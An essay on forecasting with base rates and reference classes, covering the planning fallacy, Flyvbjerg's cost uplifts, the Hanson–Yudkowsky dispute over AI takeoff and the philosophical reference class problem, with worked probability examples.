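# Reference class tennis and the selective use of base rates in the AI risk debate

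## Base rates, reference classes and the outside view

People who disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe often argue from how similar cases turned out. An optimist, who thinks an AI-caused catastrophe is unlikely, might say that every past panic about a new technology was overblown. A pessimist, who thinks such a catastrophe is likely enough to dominate other concerns, might answer that smarter species displace weaker ones. The worst outcome they have in mind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. No such event has ever happened, so each side draws on the record of something else. Critics call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" because each side answers the other's set of past cases with a set that favours its own conclusion.

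The terms "reference class" and "base rate" come from research on forecasting, where people mostly apply them to smaller questions than AI risk. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to estimate its outcome. The base rate is how often that outcome occurred in that class. The economist Bryan Caplan's *Outside First* (Econlib, 2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. A forecaster who knows a good deal about a family called the Renzettis wants to guess whether they own a pet. The sensible first step is to look up the share of American households that own one, about 62 percent.

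A forecaster who starts from the 62 percent is taking the outside view, which means working from the record of similar cases and at first setting aside the details of the present one. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details and mechanisms of the case itself, such as the size of the house or a child's allergy. The 62 percent is the forecaster's prior, the probability held before considering the specific evidence.

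Probability theory then determines how far a piece of evidence should move the prior. Suppose the Renzettis have a fenced garden, and that fenced gardens are twice as common among pet owners as among other households (an invented figure). The odds that they have a pet start at 62 to 38, and the garden doubles them to 124 to 38, a probability of about 77 percent. A forecaster who started from a prior of 10 percent would reach only 18 percent on the same evidence. When the evidence is weak, the answer depends mostly on the prior, which is why people argue over which prior to use.

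### The curriculum project and the planning fallacy

The distinction between the inside and outside views grew out of a failed textbook project. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

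He then turned to Seymour Fox, a dean of education and the team's expert on curricula, and asked how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Asked to rank the present team, he put it slightly below average. Until that moment Fox had not connected what he knew about other teams with his own forecast, which had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

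According to Kahneman, the team extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were the easy ones, and could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic trouble that followed. Other teams had also run into trouble, and their completion times included the resulting delays. Fox could use those times to predict that the book would be late without knowing what would go wrong.

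The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman acknowledges when he calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast "surely a fluke". Fox was also working from memory, and published accounts differ on the figures. One, reproduced in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, gives "an even chance of failure" rather than the 40 percent. Kahneman relies instead on the general argument that an outside view will put the forecaster in the right region "if the reference class is properly chosen". Much of the argument about AI depends on that condition.

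Better evidence comes from experiments. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had coined the term "planning fallacy" for the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, even when one knows that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7 percent finished by the date they had predicted. The students had also given a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then.

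Students also underestimated how long ordinary tasks would take. A second group expected to finish academic tasks in 5.8 days and took 10.7. For jobs like fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, they expected 5.0 days and took 9.2. They were about 70 percent sure, or a little more, that they would finish by their predicted dates, but they met roughly 40 percent of them. When Buehler and colleagues asked another group to think aloud while predicting, 71 percent of the average student's remarks described plans for the task and only 7 percent mentioned past experience.

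Their fourth study tested a remedy, and the results support the outside view less than most retellings suggest. The researchers gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. Students with no prompting were too optimistic by 1.3 days on average. Students who first recalled how they had done on similar assignments were still too optimistic by one day. The bias almost vanished (0.1 days) only among students who also had to work out what their usual habits implied for this assignment and describe how that might come true. But their predictions were no more accurate, missing by 1.9 days on average, against 1.8 for the unprompted students. Their average bias was small because predictions that were too pessimistic offset those that were too optimistic.

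The students remembered finishing most assignments about a day before the deadline. Predicting that they would do the same again would have been worse and, as the researchers point out, far too pessimistic. The one-hour tutorial may have been lighter than the assignments the students had in mind, in which case the base rate was accurate but described a different sort of task.

### Correcting a railway budget

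Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the outside view into an official procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps of what he calls reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, large enough to support statistics and narrow enough that its members really do compare with the new one.
2. Collect reliable data on how those projects turned out and establish the probability distribution of the outcomes.
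3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Flyvbjerg's reference class for rail was 46 completed projects. About half of them had overrun their budgets by 40 percent or more, and about one in ten by 68 percent or more. A planner can therefore decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and read off the "uplift", the percentage to add to the estimate, without trying to guess which particular events will disrupt the project. For a metro line initially estimated at £300 million, the budget would be about £420 million if the planner accepts a 50 percent risk of an overrun, and about £504 million if the planner accepts a 10 percent risk.

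| Risk of overrun the planner accepts | Uplift | Corrected budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 40 percent | £420 million |
| 20 percent | 57 percent | £471 million |
| 10 percent | 68 percent | £504 million |

(Flyvbjerg's own text gives £504 million for the 20 percent risk, but that sum belongs to the 68 percent uplift.)

The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, and its first recorded use was that October, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had put the base cost at £255 million and added £64 million, or 25 percent, for contingencies and optimism. The consultants Ove Arup applied the method's uplifts and calculated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. They thought even these figures were low, because the line was at an earlier stage of planning than the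 uplifts are meant for.

The procedure leaves some room for the inside view. Managers may use a smaller uplift, but only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the people who ran the projects in the reference class. The burden of proof thus falls on whoever claims that the new case is special. Optimists about AI often want to place it there too, and whether that is justified depends on how good the reference class is.

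### Tetlock's advice and the tournament evidence

Tetlock brought the outside view to a wider public through forecasting tournaments, in which thousands of volunteers assign probabilities to world events and organisers score the forecasts. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in such tournaments. In *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report that superforecasters habitually ask, "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" They look for comparison classes even when an event seems unique, then adjust for the particulars of the case. Tetlock and Gardner advise balancing the outside and inside views but offer no formula for doing so.

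Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo proposed a rule for adjusting a hunch toward the average of its reference class, which the textbook chapter *The outside view* reprints. In their example, a film executive has a hunch that a new film will sell $95 million worth of tickets, while comparable films average $40 million. If such hunches correlate with actual sales at 0.6, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the forecast should be the class average plus 0.6 of the distance from the average to the hunch: 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40), or $73 million. With a correlation of 1 the executive should keep the hunch, and with a correlation of 0 use the average. (Lovallo and Kahneman print $62 million because they subtracted 0.6 of the distance from the hunch instead of 0.4. Their version would correct reliable forecasters the most.) The rule requires a record of earlier hunches and their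 results, which film studios have but nobody has for forecasts of existential catastrophe.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) found that forecasters who used more comparison classes were more accurate. They illustrate the practice with a question from a 2019 tournament about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues trained software to detect the second sort of reasoning in forecasters' written explanations. The correlation between use of comparison classes and accuracy was 0.18 among 485 forecasters in the 2019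 tournament, and 0.32 in data from an earlier tournament that ran from 2010 to 2015.

Those figures are modest, and a correlation cannot show that using comparison classes made the forecasts more accurate. Better forecasters also wrote longer explanations and took more account of opposing arguments. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists fifteen factors associated with success for Tetlock's tournament team, in rough order of importance and confidence. Past performance in the same broad domain comes first, and the outside view comes twelfth. Karvetski and colleagues still expect forecasters who use the outside view to do better over the long run, though they grant that a shrewd judgment about an unusual leader will sometimes be more accurate than a crude class that groups dissimilar cases.

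For AI, the kind of question matters more than the size of the effect. The 2019 tournament had 399 questions, which stayed open for 97 days on average. Seventy percent concerned politics and international relations. Fifteen questions, or 4 percent, were classed as technology, and the published examples ask whether a nuclear accident of a given severity would occur within about three months and whether two Italian telecoms companies would announce a deal. Questions like these don't test how well anyone foresees the effects of a new technology over decades. Tetlock and Gardner tell readers not to try to forecast some questions, such as who will win a presidential election twelve years away, which they call "impossible to forecast now".

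Caplan goes further. He thinks most people would forecast better if they relied on base rates alone, and he scoffs at specific predictions of major disaster because almost all of them fail. He cites his record in public bets as proof of the method. The two bets he describes were about whether the Republicans would regain a branch of the US government and whether unemployment would fall below 5 percent. Both parties' fortunes and the unemployment rate have risen and fallen many times, so he had a long history to work from. His record on such questions does not show that the method is reliable for events that have never happened.

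### What the successes have in common

The outside view has done well where forecasters knew the outcomes of many past cases and the same process had produced the new case. Transport projects meet these conditions unusually well. Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, describes 258 of them in 20 countries. Nine in ten ran over budget, and the overruns did not shrink over the 70 years his data cover, despite heavy spending on better forecasting methods. He attributes this largely to incentives, because promoters compete for public funds and gain by making their costs look low. The promoter of the next railway will have the same incentives, so a planner is justified in applying the past overruns to the new line.

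It is easy to choose the wrong reference class. Lovallo and Kahneman take the case of a manager who plans a plant for making olefins (a family of basic chemicals) with a new processing technology. They suggest that other chemical plants built around new technologies may be a better class than the obvious one, existing olefin plants, because the newness of the technology may affect the outcome more than the product does. The difference could be large. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, cite a RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneering process plants, which cost more than twice their initial estimates on average. To choose between the two classes, the manager already needs some inside-view knowledge of what drives costs.

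Flyvbjerg concedes two limits that bear directly on AI. A forecast based on precedent may miss extreme outcomes that fall outside all precedents, and the right reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Neither limit worries him much, since most construction projects use well-known technology. For some questions, there may be no suitable class. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) say that people can then still state a probability that expresses their belief given the available evidence. That probability may be reasonable, but it isn't based on a count of past cases.

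Optimists and pessimists both speak as though they had a count of how cases like advanced AI have turned out. Such a count is useful only if there have been enough similar cases with known outcomes, and if those outcomes came about in the same way that the outcome of advanced AI will.

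## What "reference class tennis" means and how the charge arose

People argued over whether advanced AI has useful precedents well before anyone called the argument "reference class tennis". Two of the most persistent were Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Both thought machine intelligence would have an enormous impact and carry great risk, but they disagreed about how much history can help forecast it.

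### The mailing-list exchange of 2005

Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took in the past. He posed the question in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message he sent on 11 October to extropy-chat, a mailing list about future technology.

Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI. He argued that an outside view needs data that are close to independent draws from a single distribution. Analogies with past events do not qualify, because people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be.

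Hanson proposed a class anyway, made up of all the events that someone had predicted and said were like nothing else. He suggested finding out how many of them happened and how long they took. The fraction that happened would be a useful estimate of the chance of another such event if one knew nothing else about it, and a regression on other features of the predictions could refine that estimate.

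Yudkowsky (2005), in the same thread, called this "exactly what I think you can't do". He argued that Kahneman's curriculum team could take an outside view because its reference class, other teams writing curricula, was obvious, whereas Hanson had made up his class after the question arose, with a good idea of what he would find in it. Yudkowsky asked why the class should not be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody keeps a list of predictions of unprecedented events, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what belonged on it, and would tend to remember the failures or successes that supported their thesis. He declined to say what makes a class obvious, because a list of criteria would only give people more to bend, so two people who disagree about whether a class is obvious have nothing to appeal to.

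Hanson replied the same day that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict condition. They had warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have the information for an outside view. He said anyone can analyse any set of cases statistically, though a forecaster who drops cases because of which way they push the answer may bias the result. He thought the inside view goes wrong so often that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement". In support, he mentioned simple linear models, which add up a few measured factors and often beat human judgement. To establish that the models did better, researchers had to compare them with people on many cases with known outcomes, and no such set exists for AI.

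### Hanson's growth modes

Three years later Hanson offered a more developed class. Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) uses "singularity" for a rare jump to a faster rate of growth, and counts perhaps four so far: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The figures behind it go back to Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, who fitted curves to 54 estimates of world economic output over two million years. The model he prefers has these doubling times:

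| Growth mode | What doubles | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | World output | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

(The 6.3 years is the pace Hanson's model expects once the industrial mode has fully taken over. At the time of the paper the economy was doubling roughly every 15 years.)

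To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will match one of the last three. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks, by each of them gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year.

The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson's other model fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, and it puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, he says that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times and that the economy would then double every week to every month. But he starts from a doubling time of 15 years, which that speedup would cut to between three weeks and three months. Starting from the 6.3-year figure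 would give roughly a week to a month.

The data are also thin, with only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. The oldest mode is measured by brain size, which Hanson admits is not directly comparable with economic output. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, someone who had built a statistical model of long-run growth called the data "so bad" that elaborate math may offer no more insight than a verbal debate.

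In *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson grants that nobody can be very sure of such patterns but thinks "we'd be crazy not to notice" them. We can infer little about catastrophe from the growth figures alone, so he adds a separate argument that the pioneers of each new growth mode have gained less over everyone else than the pioneers of the mode before. He argues that people have become better at sharing information, so innovators no longer need to displace others for an idea to spread, and that economies have become more interdependent. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. He concludes that the next transition will bring moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". These are claims about mechanisms, so the part of Hanson's outside view that matters most for AI risk relies a good deal on the inside view.

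He ended by telling readers to "expect to hear excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception, and suggested that people like inside views because these let them show off inside knowledge. Yudkowsky took this as an attack on the motives of anyone who might disagree.

Yudkowsky set out an alternative that November, in a debate whose posts include Hanson's *Friendliness Factors* (2008). He called it the "weak inside view", which meant studying the causes at work and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the support strongly favored one side. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, which human engineers produced while thinking at human speed. He argued that progress should speed up if better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, though he would not say by how much. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly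 go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent. He also saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that his own series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

### A class with a success rate of zero

The word "tennis" appears in the comments on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post about contested science and predictions of doom by taw (2009), a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky remarked on how many disputes there ended in "a game of reference class tennis". He suspected that people start from an intuition they cannot inspect, then point to similar-looking cases to pass it on. He advised them to stop comparing and look at the causes inside the thing itself. In reply, taw estimated that even a fairly bad reference class is "far more reliable than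 the best inside view that can be realistically expected".

In 2010 taw applied the method to the singularity, which Yudkowsky took to mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it. Taw argued that belief in a singularity belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and that such beliefs have a success rate of 0 percent. Taw also challenged readers to find a class in which superhuman AI looked likely.

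Readers found several other reference classes. One suggested the things that science was supposedly never going to do, such as build flying machines or turn one element into another. Others objected that the industrial revolution did bring a new world, so taw's rate of zero had to be wrong. Yudkowsky put taw's doubts in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, gave that class a rate of zero too, and added "PONG". Another reader pointed out that someone can doubt a singularity without expecting everything to stay the same, so Yudkowsky's class did not fit taw's position. But taw's zero was no better supported, since taw listed no cases and had to leave out the industrial revolution to reach it.

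### Three classes for one event

Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) was a reply to taw and, in part, to Hanson. He added a reference class of his own to theirs, saying he would use it if he had to play reference class tennis. It contains huge changes in "the nature of the optimization game", meaning how well-adapted or well-designed things come about. The two past examples he named were the emergence of life from lifeless matter and, later, the point when human beings began to design things that evolution could not. He drew the lesson that anyone who expects events to continue roughly as before will end up looking absurdly cautious.

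| Who proposed the class | Past cases | What it predicts for advanced AI | What its supporter could say if it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world was coming | No such transformation | The excitement was like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel |
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy starts doubling every week or two | It was like the invention of farming |
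| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, the start of human design | One AI improves itself until it far outstrips everything else | It was like the origin of life |

Each remark in the last column would be true, but none would have helped anyone beforehand. Farming is a good comparison if AI spreads through the economy as farming did, with many people contributing and sharing the gains, but not if a single system can improve itself without help. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which of these would happen, so neither could settle the question by choosing a reference class.

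Hanson's forecast is easier to prove wrong than Yudkowsky's. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that within a century or so, the economy will shift, over no more than five years, to doubling every month or faster. Yudkowsky predicted the direction of events but gave no date. Hanson deserves credit for committing to specifics, but a test that may take a century can't help anyone choose a reference class today.

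Hanson's class also fits poorly with the view that AI will change little. One commenter thought that an economy doubling every week or two already sounded like the runaway growth Yudkowsky feared. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* defines that runaway growth, which the two called "FOOM", as a rapid and localised increase in one AI's intelligence. Much of their disagreement was over whether the increase would be localised. Hanson is optimistic that one machine won't take over, but he accepts a transformation that taw's class rules out.

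(Yudkowsky's summary mixes two of Hanson's models. He lists the doubling times from the model that gave a range of 18 days to four years, then quotes the forecast of a week or two from the other.)

Yudkowsky preferred to drop analogies and make weak inferences from causes rather than win with a reference class of his own. His main complaint was about what people can conclude from the planning-fallacy experiments. A student who always finishes homework a day before the deadline will probably do so again, which he compared to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. It then makes sense to ask when the student finished last time and ignore the student's reasons for expecting to do better. The experiments do not show whether one should ignore further arguments about self-improving AI after listing four events that differ greatly from each other and from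 AI. He called Hanson's extrapolation "an interesting argument", though he did not accept it, and he objected to the further suggestion that other considerations would probably make the estimate worse.

I think the objection holds against taw, who did want the class to settle the matter.

 It is weaker against Hanson, who had put the chance that his own series would fail as high as one half.

### The three marks and the case of "tool AI"

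Yudkowsky defined the complaint in 2012, during a dispute with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might work as a tool that advises its user, much as Google Maps plots a route and leaves the driving to a person. Yudkowsky understood him to be saying that technology in general tends to develop this way. He contrasted this with his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also looked more favourably than Yudkowsky on AI that only answers questions. The two could discuss how a particular design would work without either claiming that such things always turn out one way.

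Yudkowsky gave three marks of reference class tennis:

1. Many reference classes are available, and each participant has a different favourite.
2. The new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, if they form a natural group at all.
3. The person who cites the class does so in a way that tries to shut down counterarguments, for instance by saying that it always happens like that.

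The tool AI case has the first mark, since Hanson and others had their own preferred classes. There is a good case that it also has the second. Google Maps and the review site Yelp are far more like each other than either is like a machine with general intelligence. Plenty of software gives no advice. An email filter, for example, hides a message without recommending that the user hide it. Yudkowsky suspected that Karnofsky had chosen the boundaries of his class because of the conclusion it supported.

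The third mark is doubtful, which makes this a borderline case by Yudkowsky's own definition. Yudkowsky said he would have to look up Karnofsky's exact words to judge to what extent, "if any", Karnofsky had used the comparison to close off other possibilities. He thought it had happened a little, but less than in his own debate with Hanson. Karnofsky replied that they disagreed about how best to use such comparisons and how useful they can be, and that he would probably write more about it.

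The second mark compares how much the new case differs from members of the class with how much those members differ from each other, so a very mixed class passes easily. The origin of life and the start of human engineering are so different that self-improving AI may be no further from either than they are from each other. Yudkowsky's class could therefore pass a test that Karnofsky's fails, even though two such different events are a poor basis for a forecast.

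### Replies to the charge

Hanson replied in the comments on the 2010 post that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had spent a good deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had offered much more than one projection. He also rejected a sharp division between inside and outside views, which he placed on a continuum according to the kind of abstraction a forecaster uses. In his account, forecasters taking an outside view mostly use abstractions that are close to surface features and widely known to be useful, while those taking an inside view use more internal abstractions and need longer chains of inference. His main objection was that Yudkowsky's abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", were poorly grounded, and he asked Yudkowsky to look at how others had fared when they used them.

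Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt conversations, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post. He also asked what was supposed to happen after one side declared its abstractions closer to the surface. He suggested stripping the labels from the past events and seeing how much the bare facts tell us about AI. He thought the lesson from farming would then look weak.

A commenter on *In Defense of the Outside View* argued that all views are outside views, because everything we know about the future comes from past regularities. If so, calling a forecast an outside view gives no extra reason to trust it, and people have to compare the regularities themselves. Hanson is right that a track record should count for something. Economists have used growth rates to describe many economies, and nobody has a comparable record with self-improving machines. But most of that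 experience comes from growth within a single mode, and there have been only two or three transitions from one mode to the next.

The weak inside view has no better record. In 2009 taw asked for evidence that it beats pure chance. Hanson proposed collecting past topics, the forecasts that each style of reasoning would have given, and a verdict on who was right. This could have advanced the argument, but nobody in the exchange did it. Yudkowsky had admitted the year before that he struggled to think of a historical case in which the two methods clashed.

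In another reply, a commenter on the 2012 dispute argued that refusing to choose a reference class is itself a choice of one. Someone who insists on discussing mechanisms has in effect placed AI in the class of things that people understand best by studying details and ignoring how similar things turned out. Yudkowsky retorted that, by the same logic, atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour. The retort is effective against the idea that every argument secretly relies on a reference class, but it does not address the practical worry that reasoning from details has often gone wrong, and that a person who refuses all comparisons has given up one way of noticing when it does.

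The same commenter found a fault in the definition. Under the second and third marks, only people who reason badly can be playing reference class tennis, so anyone who makes the accusation is assuming what they ought to prove. The commenter, who had liked using the phrase, resolved to be far more hesitant about it. The fault disappears if the phrase only describes the back-and-forth, without implying that anyone has reasoned badly. One of the classes may still be right, and the accuser has to show why the other is wrong.

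### Disputes that resemble tennis

People can disagree about reference classes without playing reference class tennis. Two managers who favoured different classes for Lovallo and Kahneman's olefin plant could check the cost records for both classes and ask whether the product or the newness of the technology explains the overruns. Either could turn out to be wrong, and both would know what evidence would count against them. Hanson and Yudkowsky had no comparable records to check.

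Cherry-picking means choosing examples selectively within a reference class that both sides may accept. In the 2009 post, taw distrusted politically charged science and cited nuclear winter and macroeconomics among its failures. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong called the examples very one-sided and named some that taw had left out, including evolution, genetically modified crops and the supposed link between vaccines and autism. He could make this point without proposing a rival class, because a complete list of cases would have shown how often such science goes wrong.

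People can argue by analogy without counting any cases. Yudkowsky's *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) takes its example from the *Phaedo*. Plato argues there that life and death are opposites that come from each other, as waking and sleep do, so the living must come from the dead and our souls must exist in the underworld. Hanson resented the suggestion that his growth modes were no better than this. He argued that economists can measure growth rates in very different societies, and that two things are worth comparing whenever a useful abstraction covers both. His series does at least yield a number and a rough date, which Plato's argument does not.

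## Why every base rate depends on a choice of reference class

Hanson and Yudkowsky had run into what philosophers call the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, an outcome may be common in one and rare in another, and there is no agreed rule for choosing which class to use. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules, but most need data that nobody has for AI.

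### From Venn to Hájek

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, which first appeared in 1866. The blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints the passage. In Venn's example, eight out of ten men aged fifty live eleven more years, so we can infer something about whether John Smith, aged fifty, will reach sixty-one. But if we start with only John Smith, we have to find the right group ourselves, and his age, job, home town and medical history each put him in a different one.

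The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought it was obvious that we should use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. To estimate the man's chance of dying, we could use the death rate among men of forty or the death rate among people with tuberculosis. But if hospitals have data on enough forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, Reichenbach would have us use the death rate among them.

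This may look like a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects the main alternatives:

- On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens. The answer depends on how we divide up the cases. Someone who knows only that a ball is red, blue or green could count three possibilities, or just two (red and not red), and so give red a chance of a third or a half.
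- On the logical interpretation, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim. That degree changes with the evidence we include and the language we use to describe it.
- On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. We can describe the set-up behind a single event in many ways.
- On the subjective interpretation, a probability is a person's degree of belief.

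The subjective interpretation matters most for AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are nearly all degrees of belief. If a person's beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, the reference class problem goes away, but then 1 percent and 99 percent are equally acceptable answers. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories, because they leave it obscure why probability should guide what anyone does. If beliefs also have to fit the known frequencies, the problem returns, because we have to choose which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, makes the same reply to a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients, arguing that the doctor still has to decide which facts should constrain the belief.

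Hájek answers that every probability is conditional. Reichenbach's patient has one probability of dying given that he is forty and another given that he has tuberculosis, but no unconditional probability of dying. The two are different quantities, so they do not contradict each other. In the same way, an optimist and a pessimist could both be right about how often catastrophe follows in the reference classes they chose. Hájek concedes that the doctor still needs to know which probability to act on.

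### Meeting a bear

A LessWrong commenter used a bear to illustrate the problem. Someone who meets one could reason that it is probably harmless because most land mammals are, or that it is probably dangerous because most large predators are.

Anyone who knows about bears would use neither class. Gunther and Atkins (2025), in *Risk of bear-inflicted human injury in Yellowstone National Park*, counted the visitors whom bears injured or killed there between 1979 and 2023. They found 48 in about 139 million visits. Grizzly bears injured 39 of them and black bears six, and in three cases nobody identified the species. The risk from grizzlies depended heavily on what people were doing:

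| What visitors were doing | Injuries by grizzlies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All activities | 39 | 1 per 3.6 million visits |
| Staying near roads and buildings | 2 | 1 per 69.7 million visits |
| Camping at the roadside | 1 | 1 per 29.2 million nights |
| Camping in the backcountry | 1 | 1 per 1.9 million nights |
| Hiking on overnight backcountry trips (1992 to 2023) | 5 | 1 per 275,144 days |

A day of backcountry hiking was about 250 times as risky as a visit spent near the road. At least 24 of the 39 grizzly injuries happened when someone surprised a mother with her young. Species also matters, according to Gunther and Atkins, because grizzlies evolved in open country, where a mother had to stand and defend her cubs, while black bears evolved in forests, where cubs could climb a tree.

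These rates still don't answer the commenter's question, because most visitors never meet a bear. Someone who is already facing one needs to know how often encounters end in an attack. *Grizzly bear and American black bear interactions with people* (Gunther, Atkins and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,171 reports of how Yellowstone's bears reacted to people. Most of the bears took no notice or fled. In the backcountry, grizzlies were about 3.9 times as likely as black bears to injure someone. So the bear will probably not attack, though a grizzly in the backcountry is more worrying than a black bear near a road.

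People settled the question by recording thousands of encounters and working out what made bears attack, but nobody has a comparable record of people dealing with machines that surpass them at everything.

### Close cases and many cases

A forecaster usually has to choose between a few cases that closely resemble the new one and many that resemble it loosely. In an invented example, an outcome occurred in 3 of 10 close cases and in 100 of 1,000 loose ones. The standard error measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the underlying rate. For a rate *p* from *n* cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

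| Reference class | Rate | Standard error | 95 percent interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 close cases | 30 percent | 14 points | 7 to 65 percent |
| 1,000 loose cases | 10 percent | 1 point | 8 to 12 percent |

The loose class has a much smaller standard error, but that measures only sampling error, not the error from counting cases too different from the new one. If the true rate for cases like the new one is 30 percent, the loose class will still give about 10 percent, however many members it has.

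The loose class is still the better choice when its estimate has the smaller expected squared error, which is the squared standard error plus the squared bias. Bias here is the gap between the class's underlying rate and the rate for cases like the new one. If the close class has no bias, the loose class is better as long as its own bias is below about 14 points. We cannot determine from the data whether it is. The two observed rates differ by 20 points, but if the underlying rate were 10 percent in both classes, three or more of the ten close cases would still show the outcome about 7 percent of the time. A forecaster has to judge from other knowledge whether the loose cases work in the same way as the close ones.

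The Yellowstone figures have the same weakness once the classes become narrow. Over the whole park, grizzlies injured people about 6.5 times as often as black bears did. In backcountry campsites, however, black bears caused three injuries and a grizzly caused one. With only four injuries, Gunther and Atkins could not rule out chance, so the figures don't establish that black bears are the greater danger to campers there.

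For AI, the class of close matches is even smaller. Humanity has survived two of Hanson's transitions, farming and industry. If each had carried a 78 percent risk of ending humanity, the chance of surviving both would still have been about one in twenty, so having survived them rules out very little. Enlarging the class means adding events that are less like the arrival of advanced AI, and the two sides disagree about which of those are similar enough to count.

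### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule works when the classes fit inside one another, as forty-year-old men with tuberculosis fit inside the class of forty-year-old men. It gives no answer when two classes only partly overlap. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate this with a philosophers' puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, 10 paid to get in. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The chance that he paid is 1 percent if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 90 percent as a former Scout and 67 percent as a Canadian. Reichenbach's rule excludes the crowd, because both smaller classes fit inside it, but doesn't settle whether to use the Scouts or the Canadians.

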